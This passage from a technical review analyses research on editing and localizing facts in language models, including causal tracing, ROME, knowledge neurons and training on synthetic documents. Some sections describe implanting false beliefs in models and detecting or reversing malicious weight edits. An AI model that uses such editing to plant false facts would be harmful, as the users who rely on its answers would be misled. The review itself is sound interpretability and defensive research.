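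The gap appeared even where the edit had greatly shifted the probabilities. Averaged on a log scale, AlphaEdit made the new answer about 1.8 million times as probable as the old one on the editing question, and RLEdit made it about 3,500 times as probable. But the RLEdit models did not keep that preference when both answers were shown.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an edited model still contains the old answer. Some of the effect may come from the test itself. The options put the old answer back into the prompt, which makes any model more likely to repeat it. The test used questions on which the unedited model gave the same answer after reading its own supporting passage, so the old answers were probably harder to change than average. The instructions and options also change the text around the subject's name, which can change the key so much that the edit has only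 a weak effect. Gu and colleagues varied the order of the options, but that addresses none of these problems.

They also found that a passage arguing for a third answer could easily suppress the edit, and that repeated changes to the same fact left traces that made the model harder to change back. The first result is weak evidence about editing itself, because a contradictory passage can also sway a model on genuine facts. The second fits the view that edits add information to the weights without removing what was there.

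### Training on documents

All the weight edits above change a few matrices to fit a single sentence. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains the model on many documents that take the false fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares this method with prompting and direct weight edits. It measures how deeply a model holds an implanted fact by testing whether the fact carries over to related questions several steps away, whether it survives challenges and the model's own scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally as it does genuine facts.

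Prompting and direct weight edits failed to implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often succeeded, though facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile. The documents did not have to look real, since training on them changed Llama's answers even in many domains where the original model had rated them as highly synthetic.

Prompting did poorly in this study but best in RippleEdits, which tests something different. The RippleEdits questions come straight after the new fact, so the model only has to reason from what it has just read. In a test of depth, the model is also challenged on the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same weakness in a hybrid method, which trains a model on documents so that it will adopt whatever false fact its prompt contains. This worked better than prompting the original model,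 but the belief did not hold up when a user pushed back over several turns. Models trained directly on 10,000 documents about a single fact held up better.

Document training, which targets no particular layer, produced deeper changes than methods that targeted the layers where tracing had located facts. This isn't clear evidence against localized storage, because the methods also differ in how much text they use. ROME uses a single sentence, while the ten thousand documents include news reports, textbook passages and commentary that spell out many consequences of the fact, so the model may learn most of these consequences directly and have to infer few of them. A fairer comparison would restrict document training to the middle MLP layers and test whether the changes were still deeper.

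### What the missing ripples imply

These results may mean that an edit changes an output but not the stored fact. Surface compliance and the sudden jump in probability that Jeong and colleagues found both support this reading. But ROME-edited models also write longer text that fits the new location, so the edit does more than change one word. Ripple effects fail most clearly when they need the edit to take effect where the subject's name doesn't appear.

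The model may also store the same fact in several places, with the edited layer being only one of them. An edit at the subject's name would then leave intact the copy that the model uses to answer multi-step or reversed questions. The unedited GPT-J's success on two-fifths of the MQuAKE questions fits this well, since it would normally have to get from Pixar to Emeryville without seeing Pixar's name. This isn't proof, because the model may have gone straight from WALL-E to Emeryville.

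A third possibility is that the model never connected the facts, so editing one would not be expected to change the other. "The Eiffel Tower is in France" appears in a great deal of text, and a model could have learned it without deriving it from the fact that the tower is in Paris. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers some support. It compares the gradients of pairs of facts, where a fact's gradient is the list of weight changes that would make the fact more probable, and finds that edits spread better to related facts with similar gradients. Ripples therefore seem to depend more on shared weights than on logic, and logically related facts need not share many weights. A missing ripple would then not be evidence against the claim that the edit hit the right place for the one fact it targeted.

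These readings are hard to separate with the benchmarks above, because nobody knows how the original models connected the facts. RippleEdits checks that a model can recall the supporting facts, and MQuAKE checks that it can recall every link in the chain, but neither shows that the model derived one answer from another before the edit. The symmetry and synonym tests that Niu and colleagues later added have the same limitation. The failures are strong evidence against any claim that a successful edit changes what the model treats as true in general, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a middle layer stores one association between a name and a city.

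The benchmarks also assume that each edit has a correct set of consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024), which lists twelve open problems, questions this assumption. Earlier work had treated editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, and had asked that an edited model stay logically consistent. But people want to be able to make any edit, and some edits have many unknown consequences. Some claims used in editing tests, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are also too imprecise to have definite consequences.

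When a new belief conflicts with old ones, logic alone requires that some belief be given up but doesn't determine which. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then either the 1889 World's Fair was in Rome or the tower wasn't built for the fair, and a model could be consistent with either change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* proposes a partly artificial test setting where the right answers are well defined because they come from an idealized agent that follows the rules of probability.

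MQuAKE's own example has this problem. Its edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and the expected answer depends on the eighteenth-century engineer's post at the University of Glasgow. Someone who heard that a James Watt created WALL-E would more likely conclude that a man of that name worked at Pixar and answer "Emeryville", which MQuAKE marks wrong.

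## Comparing where facts are traced with where edits work

The best evidence that ROME edits facts where they are stored was that, averaged over many facts, causal tracing and ROME's layer sweep both gave their strongest results in the middle layers at the last subject token. In 2023, Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested whether this match also holds for single facts. If a trace shows which layer holds the Space Needle's location, editing that fact should work better in that layer than in one where the trace shows little effect. They found almost no relationship between where a fact was traced and where editing it worked best.

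### From averages to single facts

Traces and edit scores can agree on average even if they disagree for every fact. Suppose one fact's trace peaks at layer 4 and another's at layer 8, but ROME works best on the first fact at layer 8 and on the second at layer 4. Averaged over both facts, the traces and the edit scores both favour layers 4 and 8, but each fact's trace peaks at the wrong layer for editing that fact.

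Hase and colleagues point out that confirming a location by editing it leaves open whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, whether editing that component is necessary, and whether it is the best place to edit. The sweep in the ROME paper addresses the last two questions, but only on average.

They started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the facts for which GPT-J produced the right answer within its first 36 tokens. That left 652 facts, about a third of the sample. For each fact they applied ROME separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is the usual choice for this model.

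For the traces, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and took the largest effect at any token. They then expressed it as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed:

$$T_\ell = \frac{p_{\text{restored at }\ell}(o) - p_{\text{noised}}(o)}{p_{\text{clean}}(o) - p_{\text{noised}}(o)}$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the layers around $\ell$ recovered none of the right answer's lost probability, and a value of 1 means that it recovered all of it. The main measure of edit success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

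The traces of many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit in GPT-J. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. Yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%.

### Edits succeed at nearly every layer

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. The minus sign probably means little, because the correlation was near zero at most other layers, and at layer 6 it was −0.006 with Meng and colleagues' original, unscaled measures.

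Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the scores from all layers together. The fullest version has the form

$$\text{score}_{i\ell} = \alpha_\ell + \beta_\ell\, T_{i\ell} + \varepsilon_{i\ell}$$

for fact $i$ and layer $\ell$. The term $\alpha_\ell$ gives each layer its own baseline, and $\beta_\ell$ lets the tracing effect matter more at some layers than at others. The $R^2$ of a regression is the share of the variation in scores that it explains.

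| Predictors of ROME's rewrite score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Edited layer only | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect only | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once we know which layer was edited, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation in edit success. Hase and colleagues conclude that edit success is essentially unrelated to where causal tracing locates a fact.

Nearly all of the 0.947, which makes the choice of layer look very informative, seems to come from one layer. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except layer 28, the last. The published regression errors imply a total variance in the scores of about 0.10. If ROME scored 0.98 at eight layers and zero at layer 28, the differences between layers alone would produce a variance of about 0.095.

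ROME should fail at layer 28 wherever the fact is stored, because it writes its new value at the last subject token and no later attention layer can carry that value to the end of the prompt. So the regression mostly separates one layer where the edit can't work from eight where it almost always does, which leaves very little variation for the tracing effect to predict.

This weakens the result as a test of causal tracing, because a trace can't predict which edits will succeed if nearly all of them do. For the question of where facts are stored, though, the uniform success is the more important finding. ROME did almost equally well at every tested layer from the first to the 25th, so its success at any one of them is almost no evidence of which layer held the fact.

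### Rewording, neighbours and other checks

The appendix of the 2023 paper repeats the analysis with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, which are harder to max out. The table gives $R^2$ values for ROME.

| Score | Layer only | Tracing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Average of the three | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |

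The paraphrase result best answers the objection that there was nothing to predict. The layer leaves 72% of the variation in this score unexplained, and the tracing effect explains only another 2.4 percentage points. Even that small contribution doesn't clearly support tracing, because Hase and colleagues found that, for the average of the three scores, edits did somewhat worse at most layers when the tracing effect was larger.

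They also tested whether most facts might be spread across every layer, so that any edit would hit part of the fact. They picked out 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and for these the tracing effect added just 0.2 points. Results were also much the same with a larger tracing window, with GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, and when they set MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

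All these checks compare edit success with a tracing measurement that may be unreliable. Benz and colleagues found that the traced layer for the Space Needle moved from 18 to 14 when they changed "is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". If one prompt only roughly shows where a fact's trace peaks, the correlation with edit success will be low even if the true relationship is strong. The results therefore show that a single trace is a poor guide to editing, but not that a fact's location makes no difference.

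The best layer also depends on what counts as a good edit. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift (a change in what kind of thing the subject is) by how low a probability the edited model assigned to the original model's descriptions of the subject. Later layers generally did better than earlier ones on this measure, roughly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores. Including essence drift in the average reduced the differences between layers.

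### Four altered editing tasks

Causal tracing may not be able to guide edits that replace a true answer with a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks, some closer to what causal tracing does. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is Spain.

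| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring out the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

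Fact forcing closely resembles causal tracing, since both start from a scrambled subject and try to recover the right answer. It is also the only task where tracing helped noticeably, and only with fine-tuning. When five layers were fine-tuned, adding the tracing effect raised $R^2$ from 0.634 to 0.666. With ROME, it added 0.003. Hase and colleagues conclude that even for this task it is better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

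The fact-erasure result seems the most damaging to a claim about storage, because a fact should be easiest to remove from the layer that holds it, but the editing methods don't delete anything in this task. ROME, for example, looks for a new output that makes "Spain" unlikely and writes it into the layer. This can work even in a layer that never held the fact, just as writing in a different output can make "Sweden" more likely.

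Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing answer different questions, since the place that carries a fact need not be the best place to change it. They therefore don't reject tracing, but they doubt that editing experiments support conclusions drawn from it.

They also credit tracing with one success, pointing ROME to the last subject token. They add that a fact-by-fact analysis of tokens would be stronger evidence, since the comparison so far is also an average over facts.

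### Choosing layers in newer models

Researchers still use traces to choose which layers to edit, with mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing effects with edit success across the layers of two masked diffusion models. In LLaDA, the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had faded. Both correlations compare averages over facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't contradict the 2023 result. The researchers chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

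*ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which describes a method for making models forget facts, reports that in the average trace for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, the MLP effect at the last subject token peaked in the lowest layers, but editing those layers seriously damaged the models' general abilities. The researchers instead edited the middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the prompt peaked. They still used a trace to choose the layers, but they decided which token's peak to follow after seeing which edits did harm.

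*Moir* (2026), on another editing method, describes choosing the consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect in each of six models. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 in the base model to layer 14 after training to follow instructions. This training seems more likely to have changed how the model uses a subject's name than to have moved its facts up six layers.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing the traced layers with editing the last three layers in Google's Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text. The scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity differed by less than half a point. On finer-grained tests, edits to the traced layers generalized better (75.0 against 70.9) but were less specific (17.4 against 19.8). The editor uses a separately trained network to compute its changes,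 which may make it less sensitive to the choice of layer.

### How one layer can override the others

Hase and colleagues use overriding to explain why edits work in so many layers. In their data, a change to one layer seemed able to override information built up over five or ten others. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They acknowledge a problem with this explanation, which is that later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. They cite work by Zhao and colleagues as showing that arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had cited the same group's work for nearly the opposite point, that changing the order of layers has little effect. Both could be right if swapping neighbouring layers is harmless and swapping distant ones is not. A fact could then sit in any of several nearby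 layers, but this wouldn't explain why edits work equally well at layers 1 and 25.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a more detailed mechanism, dormant routes, that doesn't need the layers to be interchangeable. An MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons but outputs only 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Activity along these silent directions can still differ between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and prompts about the Colosseum. An edit can connect a silent direction that distinguishes the subject to an output that later layers respond to.

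To test this, the researchers took pairs of facts with the same relation, such as the locations of these two buildings. Copying activity between the two prompts along one learned direction in a single MLP layer often swapped the answers. Copying the layer's entire activity had a negligible effect, which suggests that the layer normally contributed little to the difference between Paris and Rome. The effect of the single direction also disappeared when they removed its silent part.

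They then showed that an intervention of this kind closely approximates ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the silent part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. This supports the override explanation, but the range starts just above layer 18, where this model is usually edited. The comparison also covers only the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the layer, not paraphrases or implied facts.

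### Reading and undoing an edit from the weights

If an edit adds a strong new signal and leaves the old fact in place, it should be possible to find the signal in the weights and remove it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports doing both. The researchers used only the edited weights because they wanted to detect malicious edits without knowing which facts an attacker had changed.

To identify the object that an edit had inserted, the researchers put each of 600 edited matrices into the model in turn. They gave the model the same five meaningless tokens each time and trained some of its other weights until it output the inserted object. On new ROME edits, the trained model output the correct object in 99% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy was between 87% and nearly 100% for relations that were not in the training set. The researchers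 attribute this accuracy mainly to the excessive probability that an edit gives to its new object.

To undo an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. Since a ROME edit has rank one, it should show up among the first terms if it is much larger than the patterns that training produced. In GPT-2 XL, the first term had almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several terms.

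The researchers then removed the largest terms and checked whether the model returned to its original answer. They tested 310 edits per model.

| Model | Original answer back after removing one term | Best result | Terms removed for best result | Edited answer still given at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
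| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 10 | 27.4% |

ROME adds a matrix to the original weights, so subtracting exactly that matrix would recover the original model, whatever the layer had stored. But the edit is so large, especially in GPT-2 XL, that it stands out from everything training put in the weight matrix it was added to. Replacing a stored entry with another of the same kind would not produce such an outlier, so the edit's size favours the override explanation.

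It doesn't show where the old fact was stored, because the original answer could come from the smaller terms of the edited matrix or from other layers. Switching off the edited MLP layer completely would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model then gave the old answer, other layers must be able to supply it.

### Choosing components by what they do

The strongest evidence that location does matter comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and think this is because methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick components near the end of the network that turn a fact into an answer. If an edit changes only those components, the fact is still present earlier in the network, and a differently phrased question can bring it out. They therefore searched for the components that look up the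 fact.

They studied Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B using questions about which sport an athlete plays. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sport from the model's hidden state. Probe accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two, so they took the MLP layers in those ranges to be the lookup stage. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such a probe, so there they first found the components that write the answer directly into the output, and then the MLP layers that most affected the answer through those components.

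Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen weights, with penalties for doing worse on other facts or general text. In one experiment they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often a model still gave the right sport, and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Attribution patching is a faster approximation to causal tracing.

| Weights that fine-tuning could change | Right sport, ordinary prompt | Right sport, multiple choice | MMLU |
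|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |

On the ordinary prompt, four of the six choices did about equally well. Their results differed on the multiple-choice questions, where the traced components did much worse than the whole model, used without localization. The lookup layers did better than the whole model, but by a much smaller margin of about nine percentage points.

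The gap was wider when the researchers edited the models to give 16 or 64 athletes a new, false sport. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited any other way. Editing the lookup layers also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact, though all the methods did about equally well on the prompts used for training.

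Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts could return by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and then asking about the other half. Models edited at the traced components recovered up to 63% of the lost answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. This is good evidence that the traced edits hid the facts without removing them. It is weaker evidence for the lookup layers in particular, because fine-tuning the whole model, all MLP layers or random components gave competitive results. The same test on CounterFact was uninformative, since no model recovered more than 7%.

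The probes show an override most directly. After edits to traced components, the model gave a different answer, but a probe could still read the athlete's true sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, the probe mostly read the new sport from those early layers. The pattern was clearest in Gemma 7B and Llama 3. In Gemma 2, fine-tuning the whole model or a random set of MLP layers worked about as well as editing the lookup layers.

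These results limit what we can conclude from the 2023 regressions. ROME's success on the prompt used for the edit hardly depends on the layer, but the robustness of a fine-tuned edit does depend on which components change. Success on the edit prompt therefore can't show where a fact is stored, though a harder test, such as robustness, might.

Still, an early edit could be more robust for a reason unrelated to storage. A false sport written into layers 2 to 7 reaches every later component, including those that handle multiple-choice questions, so it could thoroughly override the true sport even if that came from elsewhere. The low recovery after retraining is only partial evidence against this, given how well the less targeted methods did. The lookup stage also spans six or seven whole MLP layers, and Guo and colleagues left out some attention heads after layer 2 that they found also affect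 the sport representation.

Later work on forgetting also distinguishes components that affect an answer from those whose weights are worth editing. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) is about making models that handle images and text forget particular people. It cites the 2023 result as a reason not to rely on causal tracing alone, and combines tracing with tests on the weights, including transplanting them. The MLP layers chosen this way proved important for forgetting one person without damaging the rest when training used only examples of what the model should forget. Like the sports experiments, this is evidence that some layers are better targets than others, but it doesn't show that the person's identity is stored there.

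## Finding and editing grammar with the same methods

One way to check whether these methods find stored facts is to run them on something that isn't a fact. In 2024, Niu and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron search, causal tracing and ROME to rules of English grammar, such as the one that allows "these students" but not "this students". In BERT, the knowledge-neuron search found neurons for grammar about as readily as it found neurons for facts.

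### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect that makes one grammatical and the other not, such as "this student" and "this students". Such pairs are well suited to editing because a wrong determiner has one obvious form, whereas a false capital for Canada could be any other city.

The main experiment used 1,000 pairs from BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs. In each pair, the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") has to agree with the noun that follows, so "Carl cures those horses" is grammatical and "Carl cures that horses" is not. BERT fills in the determiner. The noun corresponds to the subject in a fact triple, and the determiner to the object.

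The pairs contain 283 different combinations of determiner and noun. Niu and colleagues put each combination into all 1,000 sentences, so the sentences served as rewordings of one "fact", and ran Dai and colleagues' search with the same thresholds. The table shows how often the search picked five of the neurons, as a percentage of the combinations with each determiner. Layers are numbered from 1, so layer 12 is the last.

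| Neuron | this | that | these | those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, no. 1094 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Layer 11, no. 2096 | 88 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 12, no. 1835 | 92 | 90 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 12, no. 2686 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 12, no. 1723 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

Neuron 1094 is the plural neuron and neuron 2096 is the singular one. The result for the plural neuron is very clear. For the singular neuron, the paper's main text gives 93% and 75%, while its appendix gives the 88% and 81% in the table.

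The search picked neuron 1835 more often than the neuron the researchers designated as singular. They excluded 1835 because it was very strong in the few combinations with "these" where it appeared, and because silencing it didn't isolate grammatical number. The result of exactly one neuron for each number therefore depends partly on a choice they made after seeing what the neurons did. Neuron 2686 is tied mainly to "that" and neuron 1723 to "those", which looks more like helping to produce a particular word than representing a grammatical category.

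### What silencing the neurons does

The researchers set each neuron's activation to zero and measured the probability of 24 words that can come before a noun. Silencing the plural neuron made every plural word less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It made most singular words more likely and had little effect on most words that go with either number. Silencing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

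Silencing had large relative effects on the probabilities of the four determiners. In the published figures, "this" became about 4.2 times as probable and "that" about 3.1 times, while "these" and "those" fell to about 45% and 39% of their original probability. BERT had preferred the right determiner in all 1,000 pairs, and after silencing it still did in 94.8% of them. In three other sets, with irregular nouns or an added adjective, silencing changed between 2.0% and 2.7% of BERT's choices.

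These two results are compatible. The odds between the plural and the singular word moved by a factor of about eight or nine, which changes BERT's prediction only if its original odds in favor of the right word were smaller than that. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold a lot of relevant information but that the rest of the network determines the final prediction.

They also argue that the neurons follow word frequencies rather than the grammatical rule. Silencing the plural neuron made "scattered" much less likely. That word is more common before plural nouns, but it can also come before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Their conference poster therefore states that the two neurons "are not grammatical number KNs" (knowledge neurons).

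This argument is weaker than it looks. Silencing a neuron that only signalled that the coming noun is plural would still make "scattered" less likely, because that word mostly goes with plurals. The result does show that the neuron doesn't encode a list of permitted combinations, but BERT is trained to predict missing words, which requires frequencies as well as rules.

### How similar grammar and facts look

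To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on the search's adjustable thresholds. They scaled the attribution scores for each prompt to a vector of length 1 and put the $n$ vectors side by side in a matrix. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of that matrix, the measure is

$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}.$$

This measure is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, the eight sets of determiner pairs scored between 0.55 and 0.67, well inside the 0.21 to 0.87 range for ParaRel's factual relations. The neurons for determiners and the neurons for facts were both mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues suggest from this that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts.

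The similarity is less clear in GPT-2, where the grammar sets scored 0.15 to 0.24 and every factual relation scored at least 0.27. The shared position in BERT's top layers is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the attribution score may be biased towards those layers. Silencing the neurons for subject-verb agreement had a much smaller effect in Llama 2 than in GPT-2, which the researchers attributed to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

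### Knowledge-neuron edits on facts

Knowledge-neuron edits to facts have also overturned few of a model's choices. *Editing Large Language Models* tested the method on T5-XL, which has 3 billion weights, and on GPT-J. The paper calls efficacy "reliability" and counts an edit as successful only if the new answer becomes the model's top choice.

| Test set and model | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | ROME's reliability |
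|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, T5-XL | 22.51 | 22.70 | 16.43 | – |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 11.34 | 9.40 | 90.03 | 99.18 |
| CounterFact, T5-XL | 47.86 | 46.78 | 57.10 | – |
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 1.66 | 1.38 | 58.28 | 99.80 |

Niu and colleagues argue that reliability between 1.66% and 47.86% is too low to support the claim that these neurons store facts. The edits did especially poorly on CounterFact with GPT-J, where they almost never produced the intended answer and changed about 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same.

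A failed edit is not strong evidence about storage either, because the method may just be a crude way to write a fact. The low scores count against editing a handful of neurons, and perhaps against the interpretation of individual neurons as key-value memories, but ROME's success in GPT-J suggests that they are weak evidence about MLP layers as a whole.

### Symmetry and synonyms

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME with two criteria that go beyond rewording the prompt. The first, symmetry, applies to one-to-one relations. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The second, synonymy, requires an edit to hold when a word is replaced by a synonym.

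In one example, ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer to "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer". The edited model still answered "dentist" when the prompt used "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" instead. After the edit about Canada's capital, the model still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy.

The scored tests use three sets of edits built from ParaRel. One has 703 edits that change a country's capital, another has 234 that change which country a city is the capital of, and the third has 568 that change a person's field of work. If an edit changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should then give "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a".

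| Model and edited relation | Reliability | Score on the new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, field of work | 99.82% | Synonym 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL, capital of | 96.37% | Symmetry 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL, capital | 99.79% | Symmetry 25.17% |
| Llama 2 7B, field of work | 100% | Synonym 58.36% |
| Llama 2 7B, capital of | 100% | Symmetry 33.40% |
| Llama 2 7B, capital | 100% | Symmetry 33.64% |

The symmetry scores are low, and even they may overstate the edits' effect, since the published results include no score for the unedited models. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases before any edit. If the figure for these prompts is similar, the edits had almost no effect on the reversed statement, as we would expect from a method that edits in one direction. The test also assumes that Italy loses its capital, which doesn't follow from the edit alone.

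ROME does better on the synonym scores than on the toothache example. The synonym scores measure whether an edit still holds with a different word for the *object*, and it did in more than half of the cases. The toothache example changes the *subject*, which changes the key. *Editing Large Language Models* had already tested other names for the subject in GPT-J, where ROME's edits carried over in 37.42% of cases and MEMIT's in 27.73%.

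Whether an edit shows up also depends on the form of the sentence. When Gupta and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL with zsRE's questions and then tested the same facts as sentences to complete, about 70% of the successful edits did not show up. They argue that editing with questions may teach a model how to respond to a question without changing the fact. One of their examples is a poor test, though, because it sets Martha Neumark's date of birth to 1904 and then uses the prompt "Martha Neumark was born on", which calls for a day rather than a year.

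ROME's edits to grammar were similarly narrow. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The error carried over to "The authors near the dancers" but not to sentences about pilots. They describe such edits as brittle patterns of word use. In an edit to a fact, leaving the sentences about pilots unchanged would have counted as good specificity. ROME attaches a new output to one subject, so it can't rewrite a rule that covers all subjects, and this failure doesn't show how the model stores the rule.

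### Early and late sites in grammar

Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on grammar and often found no clear division between the early MLP site and the late attention site. One example is "The key to the cabinets", where the model must choose "is". Some traces of facts also lack this division, including one from the ROME paper in which MLP layers mattered at both sites.

The results are more mixed when averaged over many prompts. For facts about people's birthplaces, the two sites were visible, and there was also a weaker MLP effect at the late site. The pattern did not hold for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, with attention strongest around layer 25 and the MLP layers strongest at layers 30 to 35.

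Some of these effects are too small to be strong evidence. The largest average effect for birthplaces was a probability change of less than 0.000002, compared with 0.087 in Meng and colleagues' traces, which used only facts that the model completed correctly. The subject-verb averages are also only a few millionths. The averages for determiners and nouns are larger, up to about 0.015, so they are better evidence that the two sites are not a general feature of how the model produces words.

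These traces also cast some doubt on the claim that one mechanism handles both facts and grammar. If facts tend to show two sites and grammatical agreement tends not to, the model may process them differently.

### Token expression patterns

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", links between patterns in the text and the words that tend to follow. These links can often be described in terms of grammar or facts, but the researchers deny that they amount to knowledge. They take their standard from philosophy, where replacing a term with an equivalent one should not change whether a statement is true. Someone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital will also accept that Canada's capital is Ottawa, but ROME's edits don't carry over to equivalent statements in this way. Niu and colleagues recommend studying the whole path through the network that produces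 an answer, including attention.

A defender of localized storage can accept nearly all of these results. Meng and colleagues claimed that middle MLP layers store *associations*, such as one between the Space Needle's name and Seattle. An association can run in one direction only, just as a printed telephone directory lists everyone's number but is nearly useless for finding out whose number you have. A store that maps patterns to likely next words should also contain grammar, since plural nouns predict "these" just as a tower's name predicts a city. Finding grammar neurons refutes the idea that these neurons specialize in facts, but they could still store facts along with grammar.

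The dispute is therefore partly about the word "knowledge". If knowledge must be symmetric and hold when synonyms are substituted, the ROME experiments show that editing an association doesn't edit knowledge. If an association from a name to a city is enough, the experiments don't show that it is stored outside the MLP layers. Under either definition, the association between the Space Needle and Seattle should survive a change in the words around the name, so if the neurons change with the wording, they don't store that association as a unit.

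### Whether rewording changes the neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on 27,610 ParaRel facts in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found the neurons separately for every wording of a fact, giving a set $\mathcal{N}_i$ for each wording $i$, and then measured how much the sets overlap:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\big|\{\,n : n \text{ is in more than one } \mathcal{N}_i\,\}\big|}{\big|\bigcup_i \mathcal{N}_i\big|}$$

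They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. This is a lenient standard. If three wordings of a fact each yield three neurons, and the only overlap is one neuron shared by two of the sets, the score is 1 in 8, or 0.125, and the fact still counts as consistent.

In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent according to all three attribution methods the researchers tried, compared with 55% in Llama 2 and 42% in GPT-2. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they could agree because they share the same errors. The researchers also report very strong statistical results for the difference between consistent and inconsistent facts, but these add no evidence, because the researchers had sorted the facts by the score they were comparing.

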